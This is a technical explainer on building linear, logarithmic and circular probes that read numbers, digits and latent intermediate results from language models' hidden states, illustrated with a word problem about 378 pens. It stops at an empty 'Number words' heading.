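# Designing probes for numbers inside language models

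## What a number probe measures

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the internal activity of a language model processing that text. The language model itself does not change during this training. The earliest probes, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces to about 2015, predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words. A number probe predicts a quantity, such as the value of a number in the prompt, one of its decimal digits, or an intermediate result that the model needs to compute an answer. Researchers use number probes to study how language models represent numbers and whether the models compute intermediate results that they don't output. Language models hold numbers in several formats at once, so a probe built for one format can miss a number that is present in another.

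### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or pieces of numbers. Some models represent 378 as one token and others as three, which affects where to apply a probe. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of steps called layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after one layer.

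Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the revision is an addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule for a standard layer, which in simplified notation is

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output

In each layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, so the hidden state at a question mark can carry traces of a number that appeared twenty tokens earlier. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Every layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so a late hidden state is a sum of many contributions, and the quantity a researcher is looking for shares the vector with all the other information stored there.

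### Fitting and testing a probe

To build a number probe, a researcher runs the language model on many prompts and records the hidden state h at one read position, meaning one token position and one layer. The researcher labels each recorded vector with y, the true value of the quantity in that prompt, then fits the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested number probes in about the simplest setting possible. They fed numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, kept the hidden state of the last token at every layer, fitted probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200. Only accuracy on the held-out numbers is evidence about the hidden states, because a hidden state in either model has 4,096 coordinates, more than twice the number of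 training examples, so a linear formula can in general match the training labels exactly, even randomly shuffled ones.

Two kinds of probe recur throughout the literature. Ridge regression outputs a number on a continuous scale, ŷ = w·h + b, and chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error over the training pairs. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training set. Logistic regression picks one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. It gives each label k its own weights and turns the scores into probabilities:

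P(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

The probe's reading is the label with the highest probability. Both formulas are linear in the hidden state, but ridge regression requires one direction in the vector space along which the quantity steadily grows, while logistic regression requires only that the labels be separable, in any order.

Belinkov points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the language model and the data it was trained on, and also on the probe and the data used to train the probe.

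### The pens problem

The running example is a short word problem: "27 boxes hold 14 pens each; 59 pens are removed; how many remain?" The obvious way to solve it is to compute 27 × 14 = 378 and then 378 − 59 = 319. A model that writes out these steps will include 378 in its output. If the model answers "319" immediately, 378 is a latent intermediate value, a number that is needed to reach the answer but appears in neither the question nor the model's output.

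The correct answer, 319, does not show that the model formed 378, because there are other ways to reach it. Since 59 is four boxes' worth of pens and three more, the model could calculate 23 × 14 − 3. It could also combine a rough estimate, something near 320, with an exact last digit, which must be 9 given the final digits 7, 4 and 9. The output would not distinguish these methods from one that calculates 378 first.

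An accurate linear probe doesn't prove that the model computed the value the probe reports. Suppose the problem is 27 × 14 − 59, and a researcher fits a ridge probe to the logarithm of the product at the last token of the question and finds that it is accurate on thousands of held-out variants. The hidden state might still hold only copies of 27 and 14 on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the probe could add the two copies and report the size of a product that the model never computed. In base 2, the logarithms are 4.75 and 3.81, which add up to 8.56, the logarithm of 378. Once the model has computed the final answer, 319, a linear probe could also get 378 by adding 59 to it, as long as the hidden state contains both numbers.

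In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) varied one token of a prompt at a time and found that every varied token left a trace at the last position of the prompt, including an irrelevant number and a colour word. In word problems of the form a + b − c, Merin also found a faint signal of the sum a + b, which was never written out, inside the model Ouro-1.4B just before the last digit of the answer. Merin could not tell this signal apart from the finished answer with c added back.

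To show convincingly that the model represents 378, a probe would therefore have to read the product on new problems more accurately than it could from copies of 27, 14 and 59 alone, and at a point where it could not be deriving the product from the answer. Showing that the model also relies on the value would require an intervention. A researcher could replace the component of the hidden state that carries 378 with the one from a problem about 28 boxes, whose product is 392, and check whether the model then writes 333.

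### Two claims in one test

All this assumes the researcher knows how a hidden state encodes 378. Published work describes at least three codes: a logarithmic code for rough size, a digit-wise code that encodes each decimal digit separately, and periodic features that encode the remainder, or residue, after division by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Here is 378 in each code, next to one number close in value and one with the same last two digits.

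| Code | 378 | 379 | 478 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-2 logarithm | 8.562 | 8.566 | 8.901 |
| Decimal digits | 3, 7, 8 | 3, 7, 9 | 4, 7, 8 |
| Residues mod 2, 5, 10, 100 | 0, 3, 8, 78 | 1, 4, 9, 79 | 0, 3, 8, 78 |

The numbers 378 and 379 have nearly the same logarithm but different residues at every period, while 378 and 478 have identical residues. A probe for size and a probe for residues therefore detect quite different patterns, and a hidden state could contain either one without the other.

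Every number probe thus tests two claims at once, that the hidden state holds the value and that the value is in the form the probe assumes. Success supports both claims, leaving aside the problem of copied inputs. Failure shows only that at least one is false, and it may well be the second. Early work often overlooked this. For example, Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

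An experiment in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) shows that that inference can be badly wrong. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, 800 additions of three-digit numbers and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model answered. They then trained several probes on the same vectors to predict the first digit of the model's answer. The regression probe did badly at every layer. Logistic regression reached about 92% in the last few layers, and so did a circular probe, which projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle. The digits lay roughly on a circle, so there was no single direction along which they rose steadily from lowest to highest, as the regression probe needed. If the researchers had tried only that probe, they could have wrongly reported that the hidden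 state didn't encode the digit.

The gap is even wider in Levy and Geva's experiment. A probe that treated the whole number as one position on a circle of 2,000 steps recovered fewer than 1% of the held-out numbers. With a separate circle for each decimal digit, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B.

For some years, low scores of this kind led people to think that language models store numbers imprecisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue that the probes were at fault. Their own probe, built from sine waves, identified numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in most of the models they tried, using the vectors that the models assign to number tokens before the first layer. The probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, although that model got only 0.05%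 of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Given such accurate arithmetic, it is more plausible that the model stores numbers in a form nobody had built a probe for than that it lacks them.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws the same conclusion from research on grammar, where a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. The right form of probe may also depend on the kind of text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a single linear probe is adequate for simple synthetic prompts but may not be enough for real scientific papers.

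A probe that is itself a neural network assumes less about the form of the representation and can pick up lines, circles and much else. Belinkov describes a school of thought that recommends using the most complex probe available to estimate how much information a hidden state contains. But a large enough network that receives 27 and 14 can learn to multiply them itself, so its success would not show that the language model had computed the product. Sun and colleagues checked whether their neural-network probes were doing addition in this way. At layer 5 the probes could already read the individual digits of both operands with accuracies between 88% and 100%, yet the sum became readable only much deeper in the model. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have managed it at layer 5. Sun and colleagues think the probes more likely sharpened partial, noisy information about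 the correct sum than found a clean copy of it, which seems a fair reading. The check does show that the later layers contain something about the sum that the same kind of probe could not read earlier.

### Readable values and intended steps

A model may not use a value that a probe can read. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a given city lies, without naming the country. From layer 12 on, a probe could read the country at the last token of the prompt with at least 92% accuracy. Replacing the entire hidden state at that token with one from a prompt about a city in another country did not change the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. Making the same replacement at the city's token, in earlier layers, changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of prompts.

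The distinction matters to anyone who tests a model with problems like the one about the pens. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. A benchmark of two-step word problems is meant to measure two-step reasoning, but the pens problem is scored only on whether the answer is 319. A model that had memorised the problem from its training data would get the same score as one that worked it out. Lin (2025), discussing psychological tests given to language models in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls what is missing response process evidence, meaning evidence that the answer came from the process that the interpretation of the score assumes. For the pens problem, that process is a multiplication followed by a subtraction.

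When a model writes out its working for 27 × 14 − 59, an evaluator can at least look for 378 in the text. Without written working, the evaluator has only the hidden state to examine, and models can handle a growing range of problems this way. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models with written reasoning switched off. The newest, GPT-5.5, correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes, which is more than enough time to work out 27 × 14 − 59. The length of question that models could answer correctly half the time had doubled about once a year since 2019.

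An evaluator who relies on a probe can misjudge such answers in two ways. If the probe adds up copied inputs, the evaluator would credit the model with a multiplication it may never have performed. A probe designed for the wrong code would find no 378 in a model that had multiplied correctly, and the evaluator might then attribute the answer to guesswork or memory.

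## Logarithmic codes and probes for size

A logarithmic code records roughly how large 378 is without recording its digits. The distance between two numbers in the code depends on their ratio, so the steps from 1 to 2, from 10 to 20 and from 500 to 1,000 are equally long. Neighbouring whole numbers therefore get closer together as they grow. On a base-2 scale, 3 and 4 are 0.415 apart, while 378 and 379 are 0.0038 apart.

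The usual probe for this code is a ridge regression that predicts log₂ x instead of x. Its reading, converted back to an ordinary number, is x̂ = 2^(w·h + b). The logarithm gives a 1% error the same weight at every size. If the training numbers run from 10 to ten billion, three-digit numbers would have almost no influence on a probe fitted to the raw values, because a 1% error on the largest number is an error of 100 million. The drawback of the logarithm is that making a nearly correct reading exact barely improves the fit. At 378, going from 1% off to exactly right lowers the squared error by about 0.0002.

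### High correlation, imprecise readings

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) ran the best-known test of such a probe in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They wrote 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits, with a and b equally long. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. These models split numbers into single digits, so the researchers probed for each input number at its last digit and for the model's answer at the last token of the prompt.

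At every layer, the readings correlated strongly with the true values, and R², the share of the variation in the target that a probe accounts for, was high. Yet at every layer, fewer than half of the readings were within 1% of the true number. Even that standard is lenient, since seven whole numbers, 375 to 381, are within 1% of 378.

Zhu and colleagues considered two explanations for the low precision, that the models use some stronger non-linear code or that they store numbers imprecisely. They also tried a small neural network as the probe, and it did no better than ridge regression. This is limited evidence about exact codes, because the network was also trained to predict log₂ x, a target that rewarded exactness just as little. Kadlčík and colleagues later fitted a logarithmic probe and a sine-wave probe to the same number vectors. The logarithmic probe, with its readings rounded to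 the nearest integer, consistently identified fewer numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers must take the sine-wave structure into account when they assess how accurately models encode numbers. The low precision in the 2024 experiment is therefore probably due more to the probe than to the models.

### What R² leaves out

High R² and poor precision are compatible because R² compares a probe's errors with the spread of the targets:

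R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the targets)

Numbers with 2 to 10 digits have base-2 logarithms between 3.3 and 33.2. If the targets are spread evenly over that range, their variance is 29.9² / 12, or about 74.5. A probe with an R² of 0.999 then has a mean squared error of 0.0745, so its typical error on the logarithmic scale is the square root of that, 0.273. Since 2^0.273 is about 1.21, the probe is typically off by around 20%. For 378, typical readings would range from 313 to 457, which includes 319, the final answer to the pens problem. A probe with normally distributed errors would need an R² above 0.99999 to bring half of its readings within 1%.

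The number of digits alone is almost enough to give a probe a high R². A probe that could read only a number's length might output about 475 for every three-digit number, 4,750 for every four-digit number and so on. If it were tested on equally many random numbers of each length, its R² would be about 0.99, but half of its readings would be wrong by a factor of more than 1.58.

In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, Zhu and colleagues found that the probe gave numbers of the same length nearly the same reading, so these numbers formed horizontal bands when readings were plotted against true values. By layer 10 the readings followed the true values closely, and in late layers they became noisier again. They conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from how many tokens it has and then refines the estimate.

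They also ran a control to separate length from value. For each question they drew a random number that had the same number of digits as the two inputs but did not appear in the text, and trained probes to predict it. These probes could use only the length, and they did consistently worse than the probes for the real inputs. The hidden states therefore contain information about size beyond the digit count, and this comparison is better evidence of that than the high R².

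### Two notations and real papers

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner converted the median error on the logarithmic scale into a percentage, which is easier to interpret. They asked models which of two numbers was larger, with one written normally and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². They fitted ridge probes at the last token of each number in seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

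In Mistral 7B, the probe on the best layer had a median error of about 2.3% and an R² above 0.998. For numbers near 378, half of the readings would therefore miss by more than about 9. The probe could tell 378 from 319, but not from 375 or 380. To recover 378 by rounding, the reading must be within 0.5 of it, or about 0.13%, so the probe would have to be about seventeen times more precise.

Precision fell sharply on real text. For 5,000 numbers from scientific papers, the median error was 19.06% and R² was 0.51. A 19% error at 378 is about 72, more than the gap between 378 and 319, so on text like this a size probe could not reliably tell the pens problem's intermediate value from its final answer. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many different roles in papers and that models may represent these in different parts of the vector space.

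The paper's probe has a median error of 19%, against 58% for the hypothetical probe that reads only length, even though its R² is far lower (0.51 against 0.99). R² can rank probes in the wrong order when they are tested on different sets of numbers, because it drops when the targets cover a narrower range and because a few very large misses can dominate the squared error. The median error, or the share of readings that round to the right integer, is more informative.

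Even within the synthetic questions, probes transferred poorly between notations. A probe trained on ordinary notation reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and in the opposite direction R² was 0.34. At least one direction in the hidden state works for both notations, since the probe that achieved an R² above 0.998 was trained on both. The poor transfer therefore doesn't show that the model stores the two kinds of number in different codes. Training on only one notation may not find the shared direction, because many others fit the training data about as well. This matters when looking for 378 in the pens problem, because the model never writes 378 in any notation, and a probe trained on written numbers may have learned something specific to how they are written.

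The hidden states also contain finer information than the size probes extracted. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their probe readings ranked them no better than chance. In four of the seven models, a logistic regression trained directly to predict which number was larger, using the last token of the prompt, was much more accurate on close pairs.

### A linear readout of a logarithm

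The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper has caused some confusion because "linearly" describes the readout, while the quantity read is log₂ x in every experiment. Equal steps along the probe's direction therefore correspond to equal ratios between numbers rather than equal differences.

Later researchers have nevertheless cited Zhu and colleagues' paper as evidence that language models represent numbers with even spacing. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, goes further and states that linear targets predicted Zhu's probe accuracy better than logarithmic ones, but Zhu and colleagues made no such comparison. Much of the apparent conflict between "linear" and "logarithmic" findings disappears once each probe's target is clear.

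A successful logarithmic probe doesn't by itself establish a logarithmic code, because the researcher chose the target. A fairer test trains one probe to predict the logarithm and another to predict the plain value, both from the same hidden states. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, linear regressions predicted the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths much more accurately than the plain difference. Part of that advantage may come from the data, because the lengths ranged from thousandths of a millimetre to thousands of kilometres, and a few enormous values would dominate any regression on plain differences.

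Log scaling matters less when the values span a narrow range. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), it did not clearly improve a neural-network probe on values of similar magnitude. A probe that treated magnitude separately outperformed the neural-network probe, whether or not the latter used log scaling.

### How the numbers are spaced

Another approach examines how a model arranges numbers without giving the analysis their values. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took inspiration from the hypothesis that people have a logarithmic mental number line, with finer resolution for small numbers. They gave six models prompts that repeated numbers in a fixed pattern and recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along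 which a set of vectors varies most. Along that direction, they measured the distance between the hidden states for numbers near 100 and those for numbers near 1,000, then between those for numbers near 1,000 and near 10,000, and so on.

Their index β is the ratio of each of these steps to the one before. An evenly spaced number line would give 10, because each step covers ten times as many numbers as the last. A logarithmic line gives 1, and a value below 1 means stronger compression. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which finds a direction related to a given target, in this case the plain numbers. The order score in the table is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the numbers lie in perfect order along the PCA direction.

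| Model | β with PCA | Order score with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.93 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression and that PLS hides it by pulling the projection towards its target. The contrast seems milder on their own index. Five of the six PLS values are well below 10, so those projections are also compressed, but less than logarithmically. The value for Mistral is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28. The spacing evidently depends on the direction measured, and a hidden state with thousands of coordinates can have several different spacings. The β of 1.14 for Llama 3.1 8B is difficult to interpret because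 the model's main direction hardly puts the numbers in order.

Length is a concern here as well. As a control, the researchers replaced the numbers with random letter strings that took up about as many tokens. The strings produced a weaker main direction in every model, but in Pythia and Mistral they still lay nearly in order of length, with order scores of 0.89. The sampling is also a limitation because, apart from 1 to 20, the numbers all came from narrow windows around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. The experiment did not include 378 or any number within 250 of it.

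The compression may originate in the training text, where small numbers are far more common than large ones. Cacioli counted about six million occurrences of whole numbers up to 1,000 in web documents and found that their frequency falls roughly as n^−0.77. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, compared nine models trained on four documented collections of text. Models trained on text with relatively more large numbers had less compressed number lines, and models with less compressed lines compared numbers more accurately. Both findings are correlations, because nobody in this work retrained a model on altered frequencies to see whether the spacing changed.

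### Twenty-six mostly round numbers

Cacioli's main experiment seems to provide strong evidence for a logarithmic code. It placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five short sentences each, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the hidden states for each number over the sentences. It then tested whether differences in logarithm or plain differences better predicted the distances between the averaged states for all 325 pairs of numbers. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, differences in logarithm were the better predictor at all 16 layers chosen in advance, which were the upper half of each network. At the best layers of the Llama model, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The logarithmic prediction was also better at every layer tested in a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, though the correlations were somewhat lower.

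Cacioli argues that this reconciles the earlier results. On this account, the overall geometry is logarithmic, linear probes succeed because the compression is smooth, and digit structure is real but secondary. The first part has good support across three orders of magnitude. The claim about digits is much weaker because of the numbers Cacioli chose:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700, 1,000

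Sixteen of these are above 10, and all of those except the number 15 end in 0. If a large part of a model's hidden state encoded the units digit, that part would be the same for 15 of the 16 numbers and would add nothing to the distances between them. The units digit does vary among the numbers from 1 to 9, but there it equals the number itself, so size and digit are hard to separate. The design can therefore hardly detect a units-digit code, or features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, since every number above 10 in the list is a multiple of 5 and only 15 is odd. A set containing 378, 379 and 478 would have tested size against digit codes, because 378 is closer in size to 379 but shares its units digit with 478.

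The paper also reports no evidence of leftover periodic structure, but Cacioli never ran the test for it. The plan was to run it only if the logarithmic, linear and power-law models all fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20 at most layers, and the lowest R² was 0.68. A good fit for size doesn't rule out a smaller periodic component, which may be enough to store an exact digit. Cacioli acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth forms of compression.

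The results were less tidy in a follow-up with more closely spaced numbers. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli tested the whole numbers from 4 to 20 and thirteen values from 70 to 130 in six models. At every layer chosen for the main analysis, the distances fitted better with an extra jump at 10 and at 100, where the number of digits changes. Between 70 and 130, logarithmic distance alone fitted poorly, and its best correlation in each model was between 0.14 and 0.44. The base-2 logarithm grows by only 0.89 over that range, so other components of the hidden state unsurprisingly become more visible. A researcher who wants to distinguish 378 from its neighbours is also working within a narrow range, rather than with numbers spread from 1 to 1,000.

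A size probe's errors may also differ from those of people, whose estimates become more variable in proportion to the number. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli measured how much the hidden state for each of the same 26 numbers varied across the five sentences. Along the main size direction, the variation shrank as numbers grew. It was greatest for numbers that are common in text, so the pattern may arise because small numbers occur in more varied contexts. It therefore makes sense to report a probe's error separately for small and large numbers.

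### Whether models calculate with size

A model could still use a number's rough size, for instance to check that its answer to the pens problem is near 320. Zhu and colleagues found only limited signs that Mistral 7B uses rough size when it adds. In the question 5678 + 1234, they replaced the layer-8 hidden state at the digit 8 with the one from the same position in a question about 9999. A size probe can read the whole number at that position, so the replacement might have turned 5678 into 9999. But the model answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234, as if only the last digit of 5678 had changed.

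Size had more influence later in the network. When the researchers pushed the hidden states at layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for the answer, the model gave a larger answer to 73% of 1,000 questions. They counted any increase as a success, including one from 6,455 to 12,515. The direction affects the answer's size, but the test doesn't show that the model reads an exact value from it.

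In comparison questions, Cacioli found that pushing Llama 3 along a size direction at layer 5 had about four times the effect of pushing it in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The direction is uncertain because it came from a probe that fitted all 26 numbers perfectly, which is easy with 4,096 coordinates.

Sasaki and colleagues studied how Qwen3-4B-Base compares two lengths. They could read the difference between the lengths' logarithms, which determines the right answer, from the model's hidden state. But for pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, this difference explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference for one answer over the other. Two cruder cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%.

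## Separate circles for each decimal digit

A size code is too coarse to separate 378 from 379, yet models often get exact sums right. Their errors hint at how they store exact numbers. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 additions of seven numbers with totals up to 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o made the same kind of error when it added 15 numbers.

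If the model held the total as a position on a number line, noise should mostly produce near misses such as 831. A second task also gives evidence against a number line. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that compares sizes should do best on pairs that differ in the hundreds digit, because those are furthest apart. Llama 3 8B got 92% of them right, compared with 97% for the tens digit and 94% for the units digit.

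### Misread digits or missed carries

Levy and Geva took these errors as a sign that the model stores each decimal digit separately and sometimes gets one wrong. Carrying is another possible explanation. The first digit of 378 + 122 depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so that depends on whether the units column carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead and guess in such cases. A wrong guess here gives 400 instead of 500, an error of 100. For two three-digit numbers, their rule predicts that the first digit will be correct 97.4% of the time. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 7B got it right 97.1% of the time and Mistral 7B 94.6%. Under this rule, the carry is ambiguous for one of the 19 possible column totals when adding two numbers, but for 36 of 64 when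 adding seven.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a related account based on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They define a carry potential, the amount that the columns to the right contribute before rounding down to a whole carry. For the hundreds digit of 378 + 122, the carry potential is 9/10 + 10/100 = 1.00, so the correct carry is 1, but any downward noise would turn it into 0. The hidden states varied smoothly with the carry potential, and errors clustered where it was close to a whole number.

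Carry errors also occur in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers with up to 100 digits. Borderline carries and misaligned numbers (the model shifts one number a few places before adding) together accounted for 88% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In these accounts, the model still works column by column, which is compatible with a digit code but doesn't require one for the numbers in the prompt. The size of the errors doesn't show whether the model uses such a code either, because a missed carry usually changes a digit by one, and so would a little noise in a code that puts neighbouring digits next to each other. Testing whether the model stores the digits separately requires looking at its hidden states.

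### The circular probe

Levy and Geva's probe places the possible values of a digit at equal distances around a circle. For a digit d in base b, the target is the point

circle(d) = [cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)]

For each digit position i, the researchers fit a matrix Pᵢ with two rows, one for the cosine and one for the sine. They choose it by least squares, minimising this sum over the training numbers:

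Σ ‖Pᵢh − circle(dᵢ)‖²

The two outputs of Pᵢh are the coordinates of a point in a plane. The function atan2 turns them into an angle between 0 and 2π, which gives the digit:

d̂ᵢ = (b/2π) · atan2(sine output, cosine output)

The result is rarely a whole number, so it has to be rounded, and b counts as 0. In base 10, each digit occupies 36° of the circle. The targets for 378 are as follows.

| Digit | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
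|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds: 3 | 108° | −0.309 | 0.951 |
| Tens: 7 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| Units: 8 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

Suppose the tens probe outputs −0.40 for the cosine and −0.70 for the sine. This point lies inside the circle, but only its angle matters. The angle is about 240°, and 240/36 is 6.67, which rounds to 7. If the hundreds and ones probes return 3 and 8, joining the digits gives 378. A reading can be off by up to 18° without changing the digit.

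High accuracy would not prove that the model arranges digits in a circle. If each of the ten digits had its own unrelated direction in the hidden state, a linear probe could map them onto a circle or a straight scale equally well. Levy and Geva found that probes with a straight scale did worse, and Sun and colleagues later found the same with Gemma 2 2B, so an arrangement close to a circle is more plausible. Levy and Geva also plotted the two main directions of variation at layer 2 of Llama 3 8B and saw the numbers from 0 to 99 run in order along one half-circle and the larger numbers along another.

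### Other bases as a control

Levy and Geva fitted these probes in 15 bases, each time holding out 200 of the 2,000 numbers. The table shows eight of the bases. A number counts as correct only if the probes get every digit right, and the scores are averages over layers 3 onwards.

| Base | 378 in this base | Digits needed up to 2,000 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101111010 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
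| 4 | 11322 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3003 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 460 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 378 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 314 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 231 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | a single symbol | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score of 0.91 corresponds to about 98% accuracy per digit if errors on the four digits are independent. The probes read all 200 held-out numbers correctly from Mistral 7B's best layer.

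The other bases serve as a control because they change only the labels, not the hidden states or the form of the probe. If the probes could work out digits from any precise encoding of a number's value, they should do about as well in base 9 or 11 as in base 10. The number of digits doesn't explain the gap, since base 13 needs one fewer digit than base 10 and still scores only 0.06.

The failure in base 2,000 is less informative. On a circle with 2,000 steps, neighbouring numbers are 0.18° apart, so a reading has to be accurate to within 0.09°, which is 200 times stricter than for a decimal digit. The low score rules out a circle precise enough to recover the number, but a less precise one could still exist.

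Base 5 is the one other base that works reasonably well, and Levy and Geva don't explain why. Part of the reason is that 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit. Similarly, 25 divides 100, so the last two decimal digits determine the last two base-5 digits. In base 9 or 11, even the last digit depends on all the decimal digits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found a similar ranking when they fitted linear probes to the number vectors of a small transformer they had trained on web text. The probes worked best for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 and had some success with 4, but were near chance with 3, 7 and 9.

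Separate decimal circles can't account for the whole base-5 score, though. In base 5, 374 is 2444 and 375 is 3000, so the second-to-last digit is 4 for the numbers from 370 to 374 and 0 from 375 to 379. This digit depends on the tens and units digits jointly. A linear probe can only add the contributions of the two circles, so its best guess for all ten numbers would lie halfway between 4 and 0, and it would get this digit right about half the time. That is too low for a score of 0.67 or 0.72 on entire numbers, so the hidden states probably also contain features that span more than one decimal digit.

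Levy and Geva presume that models favour base 10 because their training text does. Fu and colleagues tested how the base matters by training models from scratch on addition alone. When models learned addition in base 15, probes could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 from their number vectors.

### Flipping one digit

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva edited them while the model processed prompts of the form "x + 0 =". To change the tens digit of 378, for example, they reversed the part of the hidden state that lies along the tens probe's two directions. This moves the point to the opposite side of the circle, five steps away, so 7 becomes 2 and the model should answer 328. They did this at layer 3 for every number from 0 to 999, one digit at a time.

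The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases when the hundreds digit was edited, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the results were close, meaning roughly within one step of the edited digit. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time, and an edit along a straight direction for number size, adapted from Zhu and colleagues, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

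The digit circles affect the output, but the edit usually failed to produce the intended number. The edit also had to be large. Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may hold other representations of the number, or that some information may have left the position before layer 3. Because adding zero only requires copying x, the experiment doesn't show that the model calculates with the circles.

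*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) provides better evidence on calculation. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then replaced that activity with values recorded during another sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Transferring the activity of the units neurons from the second sum to the first should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, the transfer produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

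These results are notable because Llama 3 8B reads and writes a three-digit number as one token, so its input and output format does not force it to treat the columns separately. However, the groups of neurons were large. On average, about 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of them. The main experiments also left out sums with carries, where columns have to interact. Finding a separate group of neurons for each column also does not show whether the digits lie on circles.

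### Number words

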